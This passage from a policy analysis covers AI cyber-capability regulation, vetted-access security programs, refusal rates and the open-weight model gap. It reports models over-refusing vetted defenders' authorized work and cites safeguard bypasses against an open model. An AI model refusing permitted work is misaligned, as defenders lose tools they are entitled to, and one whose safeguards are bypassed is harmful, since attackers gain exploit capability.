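Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the other, though it has no evidence that this has happened. That possibility is why the public might want to know the criteria even if it fully trusts the NSA's technical work.

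Critics disagree about the remedy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, objects to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He would presumably still object if the government published the same restrictions. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would move oversight to a civilian-led system that people can see and question. But a civilian agency would not automatically be more open, since it might also classify its test.

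### What a regulator could publish

Much of the information that developers and the public need would reveal little or nothing about the test questions.

| What to publish | Who could use it | What to keep secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the dangerous ability, with examples that do and do not qualify | Developers deciding whether to come forward | The current tasks |
| The number of attempts, the budget and the tools allowed | Developers running similar tests themselves | The exact targets |
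| Old tasks, once vendors have fixed the flaws | Researchers checking whether the test measures real hacking | Tasks still in use |
| Deadlines, the grounds for a designation and a way to ask for a retest | Developers facing a mistaken designation | Classified evidence about particular attackers |
| The number of models tested and covered each year | Legislators looking for delay or favoritism | The names of unreleased models |

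A regulator could probably publish the pass mark too. A developer might try to aim just below it, but this is hard to do without seeing the tasks. In the 40-task example, a developer that deliberately stopped at 45% would still face about a one-in-three chance of designation.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already has a public program that grades AI models on data it does not share in advance, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). School exams similarly have a published syllabus and secret questions.

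The Federation of American Scientists suggests getting an outside check on the secret part from research centers that work mainly for the government and already have secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They would assess the standards, and federal agencies would make the final decision. These centers have no financial stake in whether a model is covered, so they are well placed to resist pressure from developers. They are less independent of the government, because many depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. Including some cleared experts from universities or security firms on a review panel would help make the check more independent.

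### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including cyber offense, which covers models that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making attacks easier for unskilled people or automating vulnerability discovery and exploit writing.

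This description is very broad, and a tool that helps PHP's maintainers would fit parts of it. But its breadth does less harm than that of the 2015 export proposal, because a developer whose model fits the description has to assess and reduce the risk, not apply for a license each time a foreign customer uses the model. Developers define their own risk tiers by capabilities they can measure, and they send their safety frameworks to the Commission, though the public may get only summaries.

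California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, describes a much narrower danger than the EU does. Its cyber provision covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 fits the EU's description much better. It would probably fall outside SB 53's provision, because people approved the main steps and nobody has shown damage on that scale.

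SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to large developers, who must publish a framework explaining how they define and test their own, and then follow it. They may remove details to protect security or trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The White House could apply the same rule on removing details to its own seven pages.

| | US federal framework | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
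| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those the NSA director designates | Those above 10²⁵ operations, plus any the Commission adds | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Who applies the cyber threshold | NSA director | Developer, with Commission oversight | Developer |
| Penalty | None in the order | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
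| Ways to contest a decision | None in the order | Arguments to the Commission, then the EU courts | The attorney general has to bring a case in court |

The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. It can also demand information, test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. In California only the attorney general can seek penalties, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. Both systems still have formal penalties that a court can review, whereas the federal framework relies on cooperation and the possibility of another export order.

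Axios reported that US state laws did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 mostly requires incident reports when someone has died or been hurt, or when a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and its code allows at most five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how these rules apply to a model that a company is only testing internally.

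The weakness of public rules is that developers largely grade themselves. Two companies could set different tiers for the same ability, and a company with poor tests might report a low risk in good faith. The NSA can apply the same test to every model it sees, and it does not sell models. Combining a published description with a secret government test would keep the benefits of both approaches.

### What the comment period of 2015 added

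The 2026 consultation has so far resembled the private stage of the work on intrusion software, when industry advisers did not object to a control that later drew hundreds of complaints. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can judge whether a 30-day review is workable, but they know less about how a delay would affect a hospital's security team or the maintainer of a small open-source project.

The public comments of 2015 gave officials concrete cases to test the wording on, and license estimates far higher than their own. They also left a record that members of Congress could use when questioning the officials responsible. In 2026, even well-informed outsiders are still working out the basic facts. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote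 the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. Allied governments have also had to guess, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

A bad definition would do less harm this time, at least in theory. A covered model is delayed by some weeks, while the 2015 proposal would have required licenses indefinitely. But once the government has a list of covered models, other agencies may use it for export controls or purchasing, where a bad definition would do more harm.

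Public comment is slow and favors organizations that can afford lawyers. A regulator can reduce the delay by putting a definition into effect immediately and revising it after comments, much as China did with the registration duty in its October draft. Commenters could say whether a definition covered a malware sandbox, or an agent that writes test exploits for its owner's code, without seeing any of the secret tasks.

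## Keeping the capability available to defenders

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, someone has to decide which defenders may still use it. In November 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a security research model that it rates Critical, its highest level, to a small group of approved customers. Giving vetted users capabilities that the public does not get is called trusted access. By late 2026, such programs were helping defenders, mostly at organizations that already had good security teams, find flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

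### Differential access

Trusted access is one form of differential access, which means deciding who can use an AI system's advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. A developer can choose among three broad approaches, depending on how dangerous the abilities are.

| Approach | Suitable abilities | What the developer does | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
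| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open-weight models already have | Releases the system openly, or encourages chosen defenders to adopt it through early access or subsidies | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk ones, and some that are riskier | Gives vetted groups different levels of access and monitors them | Vetting is slow and complicated, and may favor large companies |
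| Deny by default | The riskiest, such as those that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state | Admits a handful of defenders under close supervision | Attackers who get similar tools elsewhere pull ahead of everyone outside that group |

The developer first measures the model's abilities, for example on the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (a human expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer goes by the highest score, so a model at level 2 in one area and level 5 in another counts as level 5. The developer also has to allow for what customers might add, because scaffolding can make a model much more capable at little cost.

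The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who can help. It considers how many people depend on each defender and how well that defender could use and protect a powerful tool. A company that makes an operating system does well on both criteria. A water utility may be vital to its town but have nobody who can run an AI agent safely, so it might be better for the developer to give the tool to a security company that can work on the utility's behalf.

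The kind of ability matters as well as the level. Five offensive abilities each have a defensive counterpart that requires much of the same knowledge.

| Offensive ability | Defensive counterpart |
| --- | --- |
| Gathering intelligence on a target | Monitoring one's own systems and the threats to them |
| Writing malware and attack tools | Writing and automating security tools |
| Using hacking tools for routine tasks | Running and tuning security tools |
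| Staying hidden during and after an attack | Detecting intruders and responding to them |
| Getting in, through software flaws or by deceiving people | Writing secure software and closing off ways in |

A developer can use these pairs to match abilities with defenders. A national incident response team would gain most from an agent that detects intruders, and a software company from one that finds flaws. But some of these abilities are more useful to attackers than others are. An agent that detects intruders gives an attacker some idea of what to avoid, while one that finds ways into a system is directly useful to both sides. The highest-score rule ignores this difference, so taken literally it would restrict a model with state-level skill only at detection as tightly as one with the same skill at breaking in.

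### The programs of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic started from different positions. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic began that month with a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

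OpenAI's program, Daybreak, and Anthropic's, the Cyber Verification Program, have since become more alike, and both now sort users into tiers based on the users' work. The highest tier of Anthropic's program is taking in the members of Project Glasswing. The table shows what a defender needs for five of the six defensive activities.

| Defensive activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
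| Scanning one's own code | No approval | No approval |
| Patching | No approval | No approval |
| Incident response with malware analysis | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Proving a flaw with a test exploit | Daybreak Red | Defense Access to validate a flaw, Red Team Access to develop exploits |
| Authorized penetration testing | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access, or Specialized Access for systems such as power grids |

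The sixth activity, reporting flaws across borders, has no tier of its own, but every Anthropic tier covers independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure.

Uses that fall under "No approval" can still be blocked in practice. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". But the company's help pages list finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code as a permitted use. A public model usually cannot verify who owns the code it is given, so it will probably refuse some owners.

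Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI reserves Daybreak Red for businesses, with a few exceptions. Applicants may have to describe their organization, their security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security for others. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. Customers must pass a check of their security setup, and API requests must come from an approved network address. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are among the companies using the model, according to *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026).

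Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government-issued photo identification, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Organizations must give their legal name and registration number and attest to certain security controls.

To get Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must also show that the company has a serious security program, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the testers are skilled. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one recent credit for discovering a vulnerability listed in the public catalog. A smaller firm without such a credit or another accepted proof must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized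 Access.

Some requests remain prohibited for everyone. In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. In a letter of 2 September to an approved user, Anthropic (2026) put ransomware in the same category. These bans also rule out a few legitimate tests. For example, a bank that wants to know whether it could survive a denial-of-service attack has to use another tool. OpenAI's list is less specific, but it prohibits unauthorized work on systems and warns that even Daybreak Red users will have some requests refused.

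OpenAI lets users analyze only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, a condition that is hard to apply to open-source software. A researcher who decides to audit PHP, as Calif did, has no specific invitation from its developers. The open-source license arguably supplies the permission, and OpenAI itself searches open-source projects for flaws. A regulator who copied the condition into law should state that an open-source license counts as permission.

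Google has a similar program, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes all three companies as competing for security customers. This competition gives them a commercial reason to admit defenders, and perhaps also a reason to be less strict than a regulator.

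### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing produced results quickly. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, and Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model.

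OpenAI's models have also found serious flaws. The company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, the August predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, to find two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of the browser's protective layers, and Google fixed the problem after OpenAI reported it. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that Mozilla began fixing them soon after receiving the reports.

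GPT-6 Cyber also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced working exploits for 948 of them, 588 of which were previously unknown. The exploits let a user with ordinary rights take full control of a machine, the same kind of step that gave the PHP intruder control of the firewalls. With the same research setup, OpenAI's July model had produced 166 exploits.

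The Firefox results suggest that defenders need access to the newest models, because older ones are only a partial substitute. Mozilla's developers had already used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in the browser, but a later model found dozens more serious ones, some of which may have been in newly written code. An attacker with the later model would have found them too.

Repair has been much slower than discovery. Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects found an estimated 6,202 high or critical vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's May update. Independent reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the findings they checked. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports that only 97 patches had reached the projects by late May. This early count understates the eventual benefit because a careful fix takes weeks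 or months.

Open-source maintainers had become the bottleneck, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) relays a figure of 129,000 verified findings by the partners as of October, and points out that a verified vulnerability is not necessarily fixed. Anthropic conceded that month that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A known but unpatched flaw can add to the danger if word of it leaks, as happened with PHP.

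### Refusals of authorized work

A defender's request can fail because filters outside the model block it, or because the model learned during training to refuse some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
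| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters, but this raised the completion rate for the most offensive tasks by only half a percentage point. Nearly all of the remaining resistance to those tasks therefore came from the model's own training. A defender who passes the checks for Daybreak Blue gains a lot of freedom for incident response but almost none for writing exploits.

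The test covers requests that are dangerous by design. One asks for a tool that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which would help a penetration tester but is also what a thief of online accounts needs. OpenAI means its public model to refuse this, so the 1.5% completion rate does not mean that it wrongly turned away defenders 98.5% of the time. The 57.3% rate is more worrying, because OpenAI had already vetted that model's users and the model still failed to complete more than four in ten of the requests. The company acknowledged complaints about persistent refusals and trained the next model to refuse less.

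PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude had begun to reject even simple follow-up messages if something earlier in the conversation had triggered a block, so people had to restart long sessions. One researcher called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

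Approval can come quickly. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved three hours later, and says the block was correct. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes waiting a few days for approval. Both are individual accounts from people who were approved, so they probably make the process look easier than it is for the average applicant.

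Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Even two days is long in an emergency. The PHP intruder did most of the damage within two days, so a victim who applied on discovering the break-in would have spent that time waiting. Defenders therefore need approval before an incident, which favors those who plan ahead.

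The company says it is working to reduce wrongful blocks on secure coding, and approved users can report a block they think is mistaken.

### Filtering and vetting: an illustration

When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. If its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones.

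- Malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Legitimate requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980
- Legitimate share of all blocked requests: 19,980 ÷ 20,930, or about 95%

The company could truthfully say that it stops 95% of attacks, even if defenders are right to complain that 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Now suppose the company vets some users and removes the filter for them. These users send 60% of the legitimate requests. A few attackers also get into the vetted group, by lying or stealing an account, and the filter blocks none of their requests.

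| Situation | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests that get through | Legitimate share of blocked requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No vetting | 19,980 | 50 | 95% |
| Vetted accounts send 2% of malicious requests | 7,992 | 69 | 90% |
| Vetted accounts send 10% of malicious requests | 7,992 | 145 | 90% |
| Vetted accounts send 2%, and a stricter public filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 4% | 15,984 | About 30 | 94% |

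In the second row, vetting prevents about 12,000 wrongful blocks of defenders and lets 19 more malicious requests through. In the third row, defenders benefit just as much, but nearly three times as many malicious requests get through as without vetting. The program's value therefore depends heavily on how well the company keeps attackers out of the vetted group.

The last row improves on both measures. Because many defenders no longer depend on the public service, the company can tighten the public filter and still block fewer legitimate requests overall. Anthropic takes this approach by combining conservative public safeguards with vetted tiers. The tighter filter hurts defenders outside the program, who in this example face twice as many wrongful blocks as before.

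Vetting people who do exploit work would help defenders more than the table's request counts suggest, because real filters block that work much more often than routine questions. But the counts also leave out that an attacker inside the vetted group may get a stronger model than the public has, so each malicious request there could do more harm.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get only part of what companies get. OpenAI offers them Daybreak Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and other recent models unless the user belongs to an organization with Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Defense Access includes its strongest models, but the company limits exploit development to a tier for organizations. A lone researcher who suspected the PHP flaw could therefore have used Claude to check it, but perhaps not to build the attack that finally made fixing it a priority.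 In AppSec Santa's view, approval depends on public work tied to a known organization, which newcomers to the field don't have.

O'Shei worries most about volunteer maintainers. He argues that vetted companies can protect themselves, while the open-source projects they rely on have no comparable budget and have automated discovery tools used on them. This criticism applies more to GPT-6 Cyber than to Anthropic, which accepts individual maintainers and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations in April. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects that opt in. But more access produces more reports, and maintainers are already short of time to deal with them. Money and people to write patches would probably help them more than another model.

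A small hospital can apply for Defense Access with manageable paperwork, but from 15 December it will need a phishing-resistant login method and will have to stop using long-lived access keys. It will be harder for the hospital to provide someone to run the model and act on the results. Project Glasswing added healthcare organizations in June, but probably not the smallest ones. Anthropic's new program to send engineers to help critical infrastructure operators is starting with power, water, transport and government systems.

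Foreign defenders' access depends on where they operate as well as on their qualifications. The roughly 150 organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, so most countries had none in that round. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access. For later applicants, Anthropic considers the laws where an organization operates and the risk that someone diverts the technology or a government forces the organization to share it. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

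These concerns are reasonable, but they leave the company far more discretion than License Exception ACE does, which lists the countries and recipients it excludes. A European electricity company that wants Specialized Access also has to accept a review involving the US government, and it may be reluctant to reveal how it tests its grid.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and the company can later narrow or withdraw access it has granted. claudenews observes that this lets a company decide what counts as responsible research. That is tolerable while rival services exist. But if a law exempted only defenders who had passed a laboratory's checks, a refusal would amount to denying a license, and the applicant should get reasons and an independent appeal. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like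 Glasswing. Such a body could also vet researchers once for all the laboratories.

### Stolen and misused accounts

Every approved user is a target, because a stolen account gives an attacker access to the model without having to fool the reviewers. The companies' security rules mostly respond to this risk. OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys since September. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organization and Specialized Access to 25. Both tiers require background checks, organization-controlled devices, and limits on outgoing network connections. These rules would stop many thieves, but they also exclude people who work alone on their own laptops.

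Vetting is weaker against somewho qualifies honestly and then misuses the access. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, who posed as a security firm, would now have to back up that claim. A criminal gang might not bother to do so, but an intelligence service could register a company, hire two certified testers and wait a year. Some employees of genuine firms will also be tempted to sell what they find. Once approved, Helton thought the remaining block on ransomware was closer to a suggestion than a hard control.

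The companies therefore monitor what approved users do. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its program to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. Monitoring is probably the best defense against an impostor with convincing credentials, because after many steps an attack tends to look different from ordinary security work. But the data may describe a client's unpatched flaws, which would make it valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

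An agent can also misbehave when its user is honest. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from their own misbehavior as well as from misuse. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set and to be more cautious about users' intent. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive production systems. Isolation suits work on a downloaded copy of PHP, but a penetration test of a live network requires access to that network.

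Giving defenders the results instead of the model can reach more of them without creating more accounts. OSS Scanner works like this, and Anthropic also approves security firms whose staff run Claude for a customer and hand over a report. A small hospital could get a list of its weaknesses this way without hiring an expert or guarding a powerful account. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak users to serve outside customers and refers firms that want to do so to a separate partner program. The firm that provides the service still has to be trustworthy, since it would know about unpatched flaws at many hospitals.

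## Allowing for open-weight models and foreign suppliers

Vetting can keep an attacker from using GPT-6 Cyber but not GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.3 is some months behind the best closed models at hacking, so restricting the closed ones still gives defenders time. How much time depends on the size of that gap and how long the government takes to write the rule.

### The test of foreign availability

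Foreign availability is the extent to which buyers can get a controlled item from suppliers the control does not reach. Under Part 768 of the US export regulations, an item controlled on national security grounds counts as available abroad if buyers can in fact get it from a non-US source, in comparable quality, and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Quantity matters for machine tools, which a foreign factory may produce in small numbers. Once an open-weight model is uploaded, anyone can download it, so arguments about AI are mostly about quality.

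Security companies have long complained that governments ignore this test when they control software. They argue that licensing delays domestic sellers and drives away their customers, while attackers get the same tool elsewhere, including from countries outside Wassenaar. The business moves abroad, and the country that imposed the control may then import the product.

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 seemed to support this. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive license and promised customers access without borders. Risky Business made the broader argument that month in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

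But GLM-5.2 was not an equal substitute for Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Anthropic found, however, that Kimi K2.7, another Chinese model, could identify the vulnerabilities that had started the dispute. A foreign model therefore offered the ability described in Amazon's report, but probably none matched Fable overall. Because the order described no ability, it was unclear which comparison was relevant. The order also lasted less than three weeks, too short to show whether much business moved abroad.

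### Measuring the gap

In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared open and closed models for the research organization Epoch AI, using an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test exploit building (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4, a March model with 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model with 162 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best closed models had already reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

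The gap looks much smaller in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses a general index rather than a cyber one. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score that high, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Part of the difference is real, because open models seem to be further behind at hacking than in general. Much of the rest comes from when each count stops. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 because no better open model appeared over the next month. Lee and Barry's figure similarly includes about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Without those seven weeks, their figure would be roughly five months. Anthropic's researchers also describe a gap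 of about five months between Claude Mythos Preview and a comparable open model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Measurement | Abilities tested | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, mostly exploits | 6–7 months, counted to the date of comparison |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months between releases |
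| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months between releases |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, using 17 benchmarks in total. Training on public questions may inflate open models' scores. Raschka also compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview. That comparison is right for ordinary customers but understates the head start of defenders with trusted access.

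Five or six months is a reasonable planning estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability, although Lee and Barry made their comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The gap may also be shrinking, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at six to ten months for most of 2025.

### How long a restriction lasts

If open models match a closed model's hacking ability six months after its release, and the government takes three months to write a rule, the rule restricts that ability for about three months. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps between closed and open models, and for a standing rule, where the definition and threshold already exist and officials need only a month to test the model.

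| Time until an open model catches up | Rule written after the closed model's release | Standing rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | None | 1 month |
| 5 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 8 months |

If officials test the model before its release, as the US framework intends, testing uses up none of the gap. A standing rule also applies to each later closed model. Open models may catch up with each one, but defenders stay some months ahead of what attackers can download. This is probably the best answer to the claim that any control is pointless because models are available from abroad.

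However, the lower prices of open models shorten the effective gap. At advertised prices, one long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can therefore make many more attempts for the same money with a cheaper model. AISI compared models at equal numbers of attempts. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them.

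### What defenders can repair in that time

Finding a flaw takes only part of the time needed to protect users from it. The PHP team took 71 days to release a public patch after Calif reported the flaw, even though it was the team's top priority. Users then have to install the patch. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in edge devices, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

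Adding the two delays gives 103 days, so three months of restriction would not be enough even for a flaw found on the first day. Six months would be enough for flaws found in roughly the first 11 weeks. This estimate is crude, since many patches take less time than PHP's, but it suggests that taking three months to write a rule uses up the part of the gap defenders need most. Restriction also doesn't help the owners of devices that never get a patch, like the firewalls with unsupported versions of PHP.

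Defenders also have far more vulnerabilities to fix than before. At 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, reported high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. By late October, cyber responders were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet.

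Publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox become public in the source code before users receive the update. In a controlled test, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 work backward from such fixes. It built working exploits, each needing one click from the victim, for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. For these flaws, the defenders' head start ended when the fix became public, so delivering updates faster might help as much as another month of restriction.

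### Where controls can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places in the supply chain that are hard to bypass. For an open model, the plausible chokepoints are the decision to publish, the company behind the model and the computing power it needs.

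The decision to publish a model's weights matters most, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risk. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Only a government with authority over the laboratory can require it to do more. The US framework leaves out open models, and China's draft would license open-source releases almost automatically, so neither government makes much use of this power.

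The US government can also act against a foreign laboratory through the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the Commerce Department had considered using the list against Chinese AI. The list has not prevented strong open models so far. Commerce added Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company later built GLM-5.3.

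The Trump administration also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That could protect customers from a flawed model, but would have no effect on a criminal running a downloaded copy. It could also make it harder for American defenders to use these models, which they can run without sending their data to a developer, as AISI notes of open models generally.

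Just Security's article on software bans argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous and ineffective, and that governments should instead judge how each model can safely be released. The argument is convincing once weights are public, and judging releases amounts to acting at the first chokepoint. Another article, on AI competition with China, says that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world (Just Security). This objection is weaker against a cyber rule, which only has to give defenders enough time to fix vulnerabilities.

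### Chips and remote computing

Controls on computing power avoid having to define a hacking capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" among the reasons for its November 2026 rule, but the rule is based on chip counts and does not describe any cyber capability.

The rule's license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers also covers customers headquartered in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split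 up a large order. Centers that already supplied such customers have 90 days to get a license to continue.

BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

These limits are far above what an attacker needs. A server with eight H100s has about 1% of the threshold, and four such servers have about 4%. The rule could slow the training of GLM-5.3's successors, but it does little about people who already use GLM-5.3. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

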